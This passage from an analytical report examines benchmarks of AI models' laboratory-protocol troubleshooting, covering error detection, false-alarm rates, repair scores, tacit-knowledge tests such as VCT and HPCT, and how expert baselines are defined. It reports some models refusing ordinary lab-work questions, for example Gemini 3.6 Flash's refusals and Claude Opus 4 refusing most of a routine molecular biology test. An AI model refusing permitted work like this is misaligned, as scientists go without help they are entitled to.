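On the remaining tasks, models again did better at recognising an answer than at producing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on multiple-choice questions about missing details, where models were generally weaker on numerical values than on operations. When models had to write a protocol, the best model included only 43% of the steps in the reference version.

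Liu and colleagues built an agent, ProAgent, that searches BioProBench's corpus of protocols before answering. It scored 82% on the benchmark's error task, compared with 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But the questions come from the same corpus, so the agent may sometimes have found the unaltered step or a similar one. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, which come from a different source, the search raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%, or about four more correct answers.

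### How false alarms add up

BioProBench has equal numbers of sound and faulty steps, so its scores do not show how often a model's flags would be false in a longer protocol, where most steps are sound. If a 20-step protocol has one error, a model that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound steps would produce, on average, 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones. About two of every three flags would be false.

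In general, if a protocol has *e* errors and *s* sound steps, and a model catches a share *c* of the errors and flags a share *f* of the sound steps, the share of its flags that are correct is

*ce* / (*ce* + *fs*).

With one error among 20 steps, *f* affects the share of correct flags more than *c* does. If the model caught every error instead of 90%, the share would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it still caught 90% of errors but flagged 5% of sound steps instead of 10%, the share would rise to 49%.

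False alarms are also a problem when the protocol has no errors. If the model has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each step, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it has an 88% chance of flagging at least one step of a sound 20-step protocol (1 − 0.9²⁰). A scientist who used it to check protocols before starting work would rarely get a clean result.

How much false flags matter depends on the user. If a model flags three steps in a protocol and only one is faulty, an experienced biologist can quickly dismiss the other two flags. A novice may be unable to tell which flag is right, and could "correct" two sound steps along with the faulty one. The same model could therefore help an expert but harm a beginner's experiment, and a score that counts only the errors caught would not reflect this difference.

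### BioPRM's judgments of steps and whole protocols

*BioPRM* (October 2026) provides actual rates for this calculation. BioPRM is a process reward model, meaning it is trained to judge the individual steps of a piece of work as well as the whole. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and was trained on 22,423 protocols, some sound and some with planted errors. Part of the training used matched pairs that differed in a single field of one step, so that the model learned to rate the faulty version of that step as more suspicious than the sound one.

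The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. 1,345 of the protocols are correct, and 1,304 contain an error, usually only one. The model receives the scientist's request and the whole protocol, then judges each step and the protocol overall. It also assigns each error to one of four types: a wrong operation, a wrong material, a wrong parameter, or a missing prerequisite, such as a step that needs purified DNA when no earlier step has purified it.

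Accuracy is a misleading measure here because 88.5% of the steps are sound, so a program that called every step correct would score 88.5%. GPT-6-luna scored 88.3% and Claude-sonnet-5 scored 86.1%, both slightly lower. They found more than half of the errors, but they also marked enough sound steps as wrong to offset the gain in accuracy.

The table applies each model's measured rates to the 20-step protocol with one error. The first row shows the invented model from the example above.

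| Model | Errors caught | Sound steps flagged | False flags per protocol | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 1.9 | 32% |
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 0.3 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 0.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 1.6 | 26% |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 2.0 | 22% |

These figures depend on the rates staying the same in longer protocols, which nobody has tested. The protocols in the BioPRM test have at most seven steps and average between four and five. In a longer protocol, a model would have more context for judging each step, but also more to keep track of.

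Poor instructions are unlikely to explain the false alarms. Under the commercial models' prompt, unspecified quantities and plausible alternative methods did not count as errors, and a model was supposed to call a step correct unless it had a sufficient basis for objecting. Some of the alarms may come from the scoring. BioPRM's labels mark the step where a fault originates, but not automatically the later steps it would ruin. If a PCR protocol leaves out the enzyme, for example, the extension stage cannot work, yet flagging that stage could count as a false alarm.

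BioPRM also did better than the prompted models at judging whole protocols. It flagged 79.6% of the protocols with an error and 9.4% of the correct ones. GPT-6-luna flagged almost as many of the protocols with an error, 75.2%, but more than four times as large a share of the correct ones.

The comparison gives BioPRM an advantage. Its training examples came from the same process as the test questions, so it could learn what planted errors usually look like and how doubtful cases are labelled. Its developers also used 2,515 similar protocols to choose its threshold for flagging a step, whereas the commercial models gave only a yes or no. The results show that training can greatly reduce false alarms on this kind of question, but not that a small trained model understands biology better than a large commercial one.

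Missing prerequisites were the hardest type of error for BioPRM, which found and correctly labelled only 49% of them. They are also the type that most requires reading the whole protocol. The developers also tested removing information about the complete protocol from the part of the model that judges single steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell by about 3 points. The drop was fairly small, perhaps because many planted errors look wrong on their own or conflict with an earlier step, and the model still had access to everything up to the step in question.

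### Finding a fault and repairing it

LabCompiler (October 2026) is a system that repairs written protocols and turns them into instructions for laboratory robots and people. To test the repair stage, its developers built a set of 2,000 protocols with one planted error each, 500 for each of the four kinds described earlier. The model receives each protocol without a failed result or suggested answers, and must name the kind of error and return a corrected version.

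The developers generated about 4,000 candidate protocols from an existing collection, SciRecipe. They checked automatically whether each contained exactly one error of the intended kind and no unwanted changes elsewhere. They kept 2,400, using 400 to improve the system and 2,000 to test it. Five reviewers with doctorates then checked the label, the location of the error, the correction and the rest of the text in 400 of the test protocols.

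Two model graders gave each repair 2 if it was complete, 1 if it had a minor omission, and 0 if it left the fault in place or introduced a serious new one. *LabCompiler* reports the average on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight biologists checked 30% of the responses without seeing the graders' scores, and their average score differed from the graders' by less than 2 points.

Recognising the kind of error and repairing it were quite different skills. Claude Opus 5 correctly identified a deleted step in 78% of cases, but its repair score on those protocols was 39. For inconsistencies between steps, it identified the kind of error in 54% of cases and had a repair score of 56. This is probably because the correct value for an inconsistency often appears elsewhere in the text. If a protocol prepares enough reagent for 12 samples and later refers to 16, the model can make the numbers agree without correctly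 identifying the kind of error. To replace a deleted step, it has to supply the operation, reagents, amounts and times itself.

Vague instructions had the lowest repair scores, at 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the original protocol says to add 500 µl of a buffer and the altered version says to add "an appropriate amount", it may be impossible to work out the volume from the rest of the protocol. A careful scientist would ask, and LabCompiler itself leaves some ambiguities for a person to settle. The low scores may therefore reflect unanswerable questions as much as a lack of knowledge.

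GPT-5.6 Sol's average repair score across the four kinds was about 43. Its accuracy was 83% on the 108 public ProtocolQA questions, which supply both the failed result and a choice of answers. The two scores are not directly comparable, because repair scores include partial credit and the protocols differ. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence of a model's ability to repair a faulty protocol.

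An important gap in LabCompiler is that every protocol contains an error, so a model can assume that something needs fixing. The scoring penalizes repairs that damage a protocol, but it cannot measure false alarms without correct protocols. BioPRM measures false alarms but does not test repair, so no single benchmark here shows whether a model would improve or worsen a realistic mixture of good and bad protocols.

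### Planted errors and natural errors

Test writers plant errors so that they know where each error is and what the original text said. But Ho and Berg question how realistic such errors are, and their doubt seems justified in some cases. In one *BioPRM* example, the change made a data-processing step compare a file with itself, which a careful reader could notice without knowing any biology. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that using language models to prepare questions may have left subtle traces of those models in the data.

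LabCompiler's second set of questions uses 259 protocols containing errors that iGEM students made. Experts classified each error as one of the same four kinds and wrote a correction. The table compares results on these errors with results on planted errors. All three rows use the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| System | Planted: kind identified | Planted: repair score | Natural: kind identified | Natural: repair score |
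|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8% | 35.9 | 43.6% | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9% | 46.9 | 54.4% | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 77.6% | 54.0 | 76.8% | 55.5 |

The first two systems scored 7 and 12 percentage points lower at classifying natural errors than planted ones. This is unsurprising because the planted errors were made to fit the four categories, while a student's mistake might be partly an omission and partly an inconsistency. Repair scores for the two kinds of error were much closer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better on natural errors. Repair is the more practical skill, so this is mildly reassuring about the use of planted errors.

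The "memory" in the last row is a set of troubleshooting notes that LabCompiler drew from 400 non-iGEM protocols with planted errors and their corrections. The notes raised the repair score by 7 points on planted errors and by almost 10 on natural ones. The gain on natural errors suggests that planted errors have something in common with them.

The planted and natural sets may not be directly comparable, because the planted set has equal numbers of the four kinds of error and the natural set may not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair scores on planted errors ranged from 24 for vague instructions to 48 for inconsistencies, so a different mixture could raise or lower the average by several points even if errors of each kind were equally hard in both sets. A fairer comparison would match the two sets by kind of error.

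The experts also kept only student protocols with one clear main fault and a defensible correction. This was necessary for marking, but it excluded the cases least like planted errors, such as protocols with several small faults or ones that two experts would correct differently. The remaining 259 protocols therefore contain natural errors that resemble test questions. They were also written by students, who may omit and misunderstand more than the professional scientists who would use a research assistant.

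Benchmarks generally treat the original protocol as correct, but published procedures and the records made from them contain unintended errors, so the supposedly sound steps in these tests also need more scrutiny. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (Poon, Goneos and colleagues, 2026) audited a collection of step-by-step records of how laboratories prepare DNA for sequencing. An AI agent compared each record with the original documents, and a human expert decided whether the problems it flagged were real. Of the 69 confirmed problems in the audit summary, 54 were mistakes by the people who had compiled the records.

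Some of a model's false alarms could be real faults in protocols labeled correct. BioPRM's developers took the SciRecipe protocols as correct without further manual review. For the protocols they collected themselves, two reviewers judged each one independently, and the developers later removed several hundred records because of unresolved doubts. If many of the remaining "correct" protocols had faults, the measured false-alarm rates would be too high. But faults are unlikely to explain most of the alarms, because Claude-sonnet-5 flagged half of the correct protocols and BioPRM flagged fewer than a tenth. An expert could review a sample of the flagged steps and count how many objections were right, as Poon and colleagues did.

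Even a perfect collection of natural errors from written protocols would leave out much of what goes wrong in laboratories. A scientist can work from a correct PCR protocol and still get a blank gel because someone left the enzyme on the bench overnight or forgot to add primer to one tube. A model that reported an error in the protocol anyway would mislead the scientist.

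## Questions drawn from scientists' own bench work

Experienced scientists can often work out that a PCR failed because someone forgot to add the primers, since they have made the same mistake or seen a colleague make it. Published protocols contain little of this knowledge, so test writers have to get it from scientists.

Suppliers usually sell the PCR enzyme in a glycerol solution, which is denser than water. A student who adds the enzyme last and doesn't mix the tube can leave most of it at the bottom and get a faint band or a blank gel. A protocol that says only "add the enzyme" contains no real error, but it leaves out the mixing, which a scientist who has run hundreds of PCRs does out of habit and might not think to write down.

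Test writers have tried to reach tacit knowledge by collecting unpublished protocols, asking insiders for obscure facts, discarding questions that a web search can answer, and studying how scientists change published protocols. These methods make an answer harder to find in print, but they don't guarantee that it is tacit.

### Protocols that were never online

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had used in the lab, including the equipment and reagents. The scientists then wrote three questions on each protocol. Each question introduces a mistake in carrying it out, such as a poor technique for homogenising a sample (breaking it up into an even mixture), and describes the failed result. The answerer has to identify and correct the mistake in a short free-text response. After independent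 experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

OpenAI calls these "real-world" errors, although the scientists planted them. They are probably still more realistic than errors a language model introduces by changing a temperature, because the scientists know which steps people get wrong. They can also involve bad technique at a step the protocol describes correctly, which resembles the forgotten primer more than a wrong number in the text does.

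Unpublished protocols are a good defence against memorisation and web search. However, OpenAI requires scientists to significantly change several steps of any protocol adapted from a publication. If a scientist makes those changes only for the test, rather than using steps they have already used in the lab, nobody may ever have run the new version to confirm that it works.

A question based on an unpublished protocol can still be answerable from public knowledge. For example, a scientist might contribute an unpublished yeast PCR protocol and write a question in which a student doesn't mix in the enzyme. The protocol isn't online, but suppliers' instructions often tell users to mix, and a reader who knows that the enzyme is stored in glycerol, which is dense, could work out that it would sink to the bottom of the tube.

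To show that the questions require hands-on experience, OpenAI would need to compare scientists who have used a technique with equally qualified ones who have only read about it. Its published threshold, the 36.4% scored by the expert at the 80th percentile, doesn't provide that comparison. The score could be low because few people know the answers without having run these particular protocols, or because many questions have several reasonable answers and the writer recorded only one.

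The questions also come in groups of three, one group per protocol, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 4.0 percentage points if all 156 answers were independent, but 6.9 points if each protocol's three answers were always all right or all wrong. The true figure is probably between the two, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

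### Insider knowledge in multiple-choice form

OpenAI created another unpublished set with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The multiple-choice questions cover all five stages of what OpenAI calls the biothreat creation process and focus on points where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold someone back. OpenAI's definitions, given earlier, call for obscure answers that should be available only from people in the field or from having tried the protocol.

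Scientists who write questions from their own bench work can't easily be sure that answering them requires bench experience. They may remember learning something at the bench, but they can't know that nobody has ever posted it on a forum or that a clever outsider couldn't deduce it. The multiple-choice format makes this even less certain.

If a model scores well above chance on such a set, some of the questions must be answerable without trying the protocols. The model may have seen the answers in its training data, worked them out from general principles, or ruled out the other options. Keeping the set private doesn't prevent this, because it hides the questions but not the underlying facts.

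Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. Models sometimes decline these questions or give a safe but incomplete answer, so OpenAI also calculates the score with every such response counted as a success. Three recent models beat the experts' consensus score of 80% only when these responses count as successes.

### Virologists' questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit that works on biological threats. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of virologists as 57, perhaps because some contributors had no questions in the final test. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average.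 Each question describes a laboratory scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts also tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio excluded general molecular and cell biology from the test, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

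In an undated guide, apparently from the same project, SecureBio told question writers that a trained biologist from a different field should not be able to find the answer easily, even after a fairly serious literature search. It also told them not to draft questions with language models, partly to keep the material out of training data.

The web-search filter is better evidence of obscurity than a writer's opinion, because someone looked for the answer. But it measures what a non-expert can find, and non-experts often don't know what to search for. If they searched for causes of a blank PCR gel, they would find long lists and might not recognise "enzyme not mixed" as the right cause. A model may have read all those lists and many discussions of them. The filter therefore removes questions whose answers are easy to look up, but keeps some whose answers are scattered across many documents.

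It also tends to keep questions whose listed answers are wrong, since a non-expert is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. SecureBio relied on peer review to catch these, but still noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. Either the models or the experts could be wrong. The July 2026 version described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has 279 questions. The number without images rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as removing others.

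Peer review limits a test of tacit knowledge because reviewers can only confirm answers they know or can work out. A scientist may know that one old machine in their lab runs two degrees too hot, which is valuable practical knowledge, but no outside reviewer could verify it. Review makes a test fairer by selecting knowledge that experts share, but that knowledge is also the most likely to be on the internet.

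The images are probably the part of VCT closest to bench skill. Suppose a PCR gel has a faint blur near the bottom. An experienced scientist may recognise it as primer dimer, a short by-product that forms when primers stick to each other. A text question has to describe the blur, and a writer who calls it "a faint band about 50 letters long" has already done much of the interpretation. With a photograph, the answerer has to interpret the blur. Scores based only on the questions without images, such as those in the Beam report, do not measure this skill.

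### How SecureBio's questions are marked

VCT questions can be open-ended, but OpenAI and the Beam report both use a version in which the answerer selects every correct statement from a list. The Beam report's lists have four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it includes all the correct statements and no incorrect ones.

This makes guessing almost useless but greatly magnifies small errors. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *p*, and the judgments are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is

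*p*ⁿ.

Someone who judges 90% of statements correctly would score 66% on questions with four statements and 35% on questions with ten. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, a score that a person could get on questions with six statements while judging 78% of the statements correctly.

A related set of 350 SecureBio virology questions also suggests that the format matters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an average human score of 40% on that set. The comparison is rough because the two sets are not identical, but the lower score on the multi-select version is consistent with stricter marking.

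Exact matching is also awkward for practical advice, which is often a matter of degree. In the PCR with the unmixed enzyme, mixing the tube next time is clearly right. Running five more cycles might rescue a faint band, but most scientists would call it a poor solution. A question writer who includes it as a statement has to mark it correct or incorrect, and an expert who disagrees gets the whole question wrong.

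SecureBio modelled its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) on VCT. Specialists wrote and validated the 100 questions in the July 2026 version, none of which include images. The questions cover practical work with human pathogens that an expert panel selected for their potential for misuse. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists HPCT among several non-public tests meant to test more than textbook knowledge. HPCT differs from VCT mainly in subject. A more dangerous subject makes a question more relevant to risk, but it doesn't make the answer depend more on tacit knowledge, and leaving out images probably makes HPCT less suited to testing trained perception.

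HPCT's subject also causes more refusals. In an assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of HPCT questions and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%. SecureBio also calculates scores on only the questions a model answered. This is reasonable, but it inflates the score of a model that tends to refuse the harder questions. Comparison with SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test might help. That test has the same format but is less likely to trigger refusals because it covers routine methods, such as putting DNA into bacteria. Claude Opus 4 still refused more than half of it.

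### Changes recovered from laboratory records

All of these tests depend on what scientists think of when asked to write a question. BenchBench-Protocol, which Benchling released in August 2026, takes its tasks from records of real work. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that the changes an expert invents for a test may differ from those scientists make in practice, which depend on earlier results and the available reagents and instruments.

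Each question is based on the differences between a published protocol and a version that scientists had modified on Benchling's software for their own experiments. The question is phrased as a scientist might ask it. The marking rubric, based on the same differences, covers both the change and its effects on later steps. The model receives the question and the published protocol, can search the web, and gives one free-text answer with its reasons.

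At least two scientists reviewed each task. Every reviewer had a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years of experience as a scientist. A task stayed in the set only if it received one of the top two ratings for the question's relevance, its scientific soundness, the rubric's accuracy and the overall quality. Reviewers also rated the depth of the rubric's reasoning, but a lower rating for depth did not exclude a task. The final set has 149 tasks from 96 protocols.

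The largest subject areas are protein biochemistry (32 tasks), cell culture (27), and molecular biology and cloning (26). The main purpose is auditing a plan in 38 tasks, interpreting a result in 35, troubleshooting in 29 (only about a fifth of the total), advising on what to record in 23, adapting a procedure in 14, doing a calculation in six, and proposing a follow-up experiment in four. Deciding which batch numbers and instrument settings to record is useful, but it seems further from hands-on skill than troubleshooting is.

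Suppose a scientist has a PCR protocol for a 400-letter stretch of yeast DNA and wants to copy 2,000 letters instead. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to lengthening the extension stage, 2 to adjusting the gel so that it separates longer pieces, and 1 to choosing a suitable size marker. The grader gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points. If *w* is the weight of a criterion and *s* its points, the score is

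sum of (*w* × *s*) / sum of (2 × *w*).

An answer with full marks for the extension stage, half marks for the gel and nothing for the marker would score (10 + 2 + 0)/16, or 75%. Unlike exact matching, this scoring gives an incomplete answer some credit, with more credit for the parts that would matter most in the experiment.

### Results on BenchBench-Protocol

Sivakumar and colleagues ran nine models at their highest reasoning settings, ten times on each task. Refusals and answers in the wrong format scored zero.

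| Model | Average score | Best of ten | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

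Claude Opus 5's lead is far too large to be chance, as the 95% confidence interval for its score is 56.8% to 61.5%. The order of the other models is less certain. GLM 5.2 would average about 42% if only its valid answers were counted, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's average. All of Gemini 3.6 Flash's invalid answers were refusals, which is surprising for questions about ordinary laboratory work.

The best-of-ten column uses the highest-scoring of the ten answers to each task. Kimi K3 gained 17 points this way and GPT-5.6 Sol only 10, because Kimi K3's answers varied more. Sivakumar and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound for a scientist who compares several answers before acting on one. The scientist would have to recognise the best answer without the rubric, which an expert might often manage but a beginner lacks the judgment to do. Even with perfect selection, Claude Opus 5 missed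 about a quarter of the available credit.

GPT-5.6 Terra graded all the answers, including its own. As a check, Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks. The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one point. However, Claude Opus 5 gave every model a higher average, by 5.7 percentage points overall, and none of the confidence intervals for the increases includes zero. These figures don't support Sivakumar and colleagues' conclusion that there were no significant differences in scoring. Claude Opus 5 raised its own average the most, by almost 11 percentage points, but it still led by about 7 percentage points when GPT-5.6 Terra graded the same tasks, so its first place doesn't depend on grading itself.

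Reading the failed answers showed that models did comparatively well when they had to draw a conclusion from experimental evidence, but worse when they needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely or best approach. Singhal's announcement, *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, gives examples of models ignoring calibration when interpreting a measurement, treating a sample as pure despite visible signs that it wasn't, and missing subtle changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

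This may be a real weakness, but experts are also most likely to disagree on the tasks that ask for the "best" approach. A scientist might lengthen an incubation because it improved the result, because it suited their schedule, or because a supervisor always did it that way. Singhal acknowledges that Benchling had to separate "idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning". Expert reviewers made that judgment, and Sivakumar and colleagues do not report testing the changes in new experiments.

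An expert baseline would help to distinguish weak models from arbitrary rubric answers. If experts scored 90% on these tasks, the models would clearly lack something, whereas a score of 50% would make the rubrics a more likely cause. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure a baseline and instead rely on the reviewers' judgment that the tasks were answerable. This is a weak substitute, because agreeing with an answer is much easier than producing it. VCT's questions also passed expert review, yet virologists got only about a fifth of them right.

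Benchling also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software to more than 1,300 biotechnology companies, and Singhal's announcement offers to help them evaluate and improve AI. Singhal argues that models need to learn from real experiments and their "messy outcomes", which Benchling's customers record on its platform. This interest does not make the scores wrong, but Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately selected difficult tasks, so the gap partly reflects their choices and probably overstates how often models fail at routine changes.

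*K-Bench*, from another company, describes BenchBench-Protocol as the most similar benchmark to its own because both use scientists' real work. It notes that both give up a clean reference answer for realism. That seems fair, because a scientist's change to a protocol, unlike the correction of a planted error, was one of several reasonable decisions.

### Whether written questions can test tacit knowledge

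Evaluators don't agree on which tests measure tacit knowledge. SecureBio calls VCT its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". OpenAI lists its version of the virology questions under wet-lab capabilities and uses the "tacit knowledge" label for TroubleshootingBench and the Gryphon set. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* groups VCT and HPCT with WMDP's fact-recall questions under "formal and tacit" knowledge, and puts ProtocolQA under experimental design.

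The main objection to all of these labels is that someone must put an answer into words before it can be checked. Once "mix the tube, because the enzyme sinks" is in an answer key, anyone can learn it by reading. Strictly defined, tacit knowledge is what people cannot put into words, so no written test can measure it. These tests measure knowledge that people could have written down but mostly didn't.

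Writing the question also removes part of the problem. A student with a blank gel has done many steps that day and has no reason to remember not mixing a tube. When the question includes "the student added the enzyme last and did not mix the tube", the writer has already picked out the event that matters. Without that detail, the question may be unanswerable, because many other mistakes also produce a blank gel. The answerer therefore gets help noticing the mistake, which may be the hardest part of troubleshooting for a beginner.

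The test writers argue that people learn much of their laboratory work through advice given in words. SecureBio describes PhD students showing colleagues pictures of their cells or gels, sharing pages of their notebooks and asking what to try next. The colleagues reply in words, so a written question can imitate the exchange quite well. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model that did as well on similar problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, although none was using language models for their work at the time.

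This is a good argument for the tests, but a weaker one for calling the knowledge tacit. A beginner who needs to know why a PCR failed doesn't care whether the answer was once hard to express. If a model gives advice that was previously available only from an experienced colleague, that is a real change, and VCT is a reasonable way to look for it. But SecureBio attributes the models' success to combining information scattered across papers, forums and patents. The knowledge was tacit in the sense that individual scientists had learned it from experience, but much of it was already written down somewhere.

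A high score is therefore evidence that a model can find and combine obscure written knowledge, and perhaps reason beyond it. It is little evidence of whether the model has knowledge that was never written down. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a similar pattern on computer-based tasks, where models did best when the work was well documented and involved coding.

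A related objection is that someone needs considerable expertise to ask such detailed questions. SecureBio concedes this is partly true, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck. Photographs make this reply more convincing, since a student can photograph a gel without knowing what to call the blur on it. But the student still has to photograph the right thing, and would have no reason to photograph an unmixed tube that looks normal.

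A good colleague would ask questions, such as whether the student had mixed the tube. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that models can't do this in their single-turn format and might do better if they could. Models also get a single turn on VCT and HPCT in the Beam report. So these results could understate how much a model would help in a real conversation, even though the selected details make each problem easier than it would be in the lab.

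Some of this uncertainty could be reduced without a laboratory trial. Test writers could give the same questions to scientists who have used a technique and to similarly qualified scientists who have only studied it. If the two groups scored about the same, the questions would not be measuring hands-on experience, even if the answers were obscure. Test writers could also replace a short scenario with the student's complete notes and unedited photographs from the day, so that the answerer had to find the relevant detail. A large drop in scores would suggest that much of the original questions' difficulty had been removed by selecting that detail in advance.

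## Frontier models' scores against those of trained scientists

By September 2026, the strongest models outscored trained scientists on most written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, sometimes by a factor of two. The clearest exception is the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, where OpenAI's models still fall short of the threshold OpenAI set from its experts' scores. How much these comparisons mean depends partly on how developers combine scientists' scores into one number and how they handle models' refusals to answer.

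### Scores by test

The newest results for closed models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has "High" biological capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It sets an indicative threshold for each test based on experts' scores. The table shows Astra's results on those four tests, with refusals counted as wrong, and other models' results on five other tests.

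| Test | Experts' score | Experts | Model | Model's score | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | FutureHouse's participants | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | October 2026 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% (80th percentile) | 19 scientists with PhDs | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | September 2026 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 12 scientists with PhDs | GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | September 2026 |
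| Gryphon set | 80% (consensus) | Number not given | GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | September 2026 |
| VCT, with images | 22.1% (mean), 31% (about 80th percentile) | 36 virologists | GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | September 2026 |
| VCT, text only | 21.1% | Virologists | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 2026 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (above the median) | Biologists, on matched questions | Beam | 61.0% | 2026 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (above the median) | Biologists, on matched questions | Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 2026 |
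| BioLP-bench | 38% | Graduate students | Grok-4.1 Thinking | 37.0% | Undated |

The GPT-5.6 Sol score comes from *LabCompiler*. The three rows after Astra's come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which compares 13 open-weight models. The weakest of the 13 scored 48.3% on the pathogen test and 43.2% on the molecular biology test, above the expert figures for both. The 79% and 38% baselines are the figures usually quoted for their tests, but they come with little detail, so the first and last rows are weaker evidence than the others.

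The BioLP-bench result is also second-hand. LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page lists only one model, Grok-4.1 Thinking, which is practically level with the graduate students. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives scores for four open-weight models, from 12.5% for Qwen3-Coder to 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b, all clearly below 38%. All these models are from 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated November. Current frontier models would probably do better, so the table isn't evidence that BioLP-bench is still too hard for them.

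OpenAI later added results for two other members of the GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on VCT, 44.4% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 79.2% on the Gryphon set and 45.3% on TroubleshootingBench. GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1%, 34.9%, 69.2% and 38.6% on the same benchmarks. Like Astra, both models did well on virology and poorly on ProtocolQA.

### Means, medians, percentiles and consensus

An expert baseline often differs from the score of a typical expert. Suppose ten scientists take a test and score 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 50, 60 and 90%. The median, halfway between the two middle scores, is 35%. The mean is 39% because the one very high score pulls it up. The 80th percentile is between 50% and 60%, depending on the method of calculation. A model that scores 45% is above the median and the mean but below the 80th percentile, so a developer could truthfully report that it had passed or failed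 the expert baseline, depending on which figure was used as the baseline.

A consensus score can't be calculated from this list because it depends on the experts' individual answers. The evaluator takes the most common expert response to each question and marks those responses as if one person had given them. The result is usually higher than most members of the group would score alone. If five scientists each answer 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right on 68% of the questions. With 19 scientists, the figure rises to 81%.

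Biologists' mistakes are correlated. If most biologists have learned the same wrong explanation for a failed experiment, asking more of them makes the consensus more likely to be wrong. Consensus is also harder to define for free-text answers, because someone has to decide whether "lower the temperature" and "anneal at 58 °C" are the same answer.

The Gryphon set is multiple choice, so its consensus baseline of 80% is straightforward. The individual experts probably scored lower, so a model could do better than most of them and still miss the threshold. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI also took a consensus of each model's answers, having it answer every question 32 times. Taking a consensus probably helps a model less than it helps a group of people with different training, because all 32 answers reflect the same gaps in knowledge. On the other three tests, OpenAI reports the average accuracy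 of single attempts.

OpenAI has described the 54% expert score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended in two ways. In March 2026, it called the score the consensus of its 19 scientists. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and the Astra card both report it as the 80th percentile. The newer label may be more accurate, since both documents use it and also apply it to the expert score on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI does not explain the change.

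Under either label, 54% is probably higher than a typical scientist's score. If it is the 80th percentile, about 15 of the 19 scientists scored 54% or less, and Astra's 41.4% could be above or below the median. Earlier reports that all of OpenAI's models "underperform" the experts on this test therefore show that the models fall short of a demanding threshold, but not that they are worse than the average scientist with a PhD and a year in the lab.

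The virology baseline of 22.1% also changed labels, from a median in March to a mean later. This matters less because the gap between the baseline and the models' scores is so large. OpenAI set its threshold for the test at 31%, rounding up the 30.8% that SecureBio reports for the 78th percentile. The odd percentile is probably due to the group's size. With 36 experts, the 28th from the bottom is at the 78th percentile, and the 29th is above the 80th.

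### What the experts had to work with

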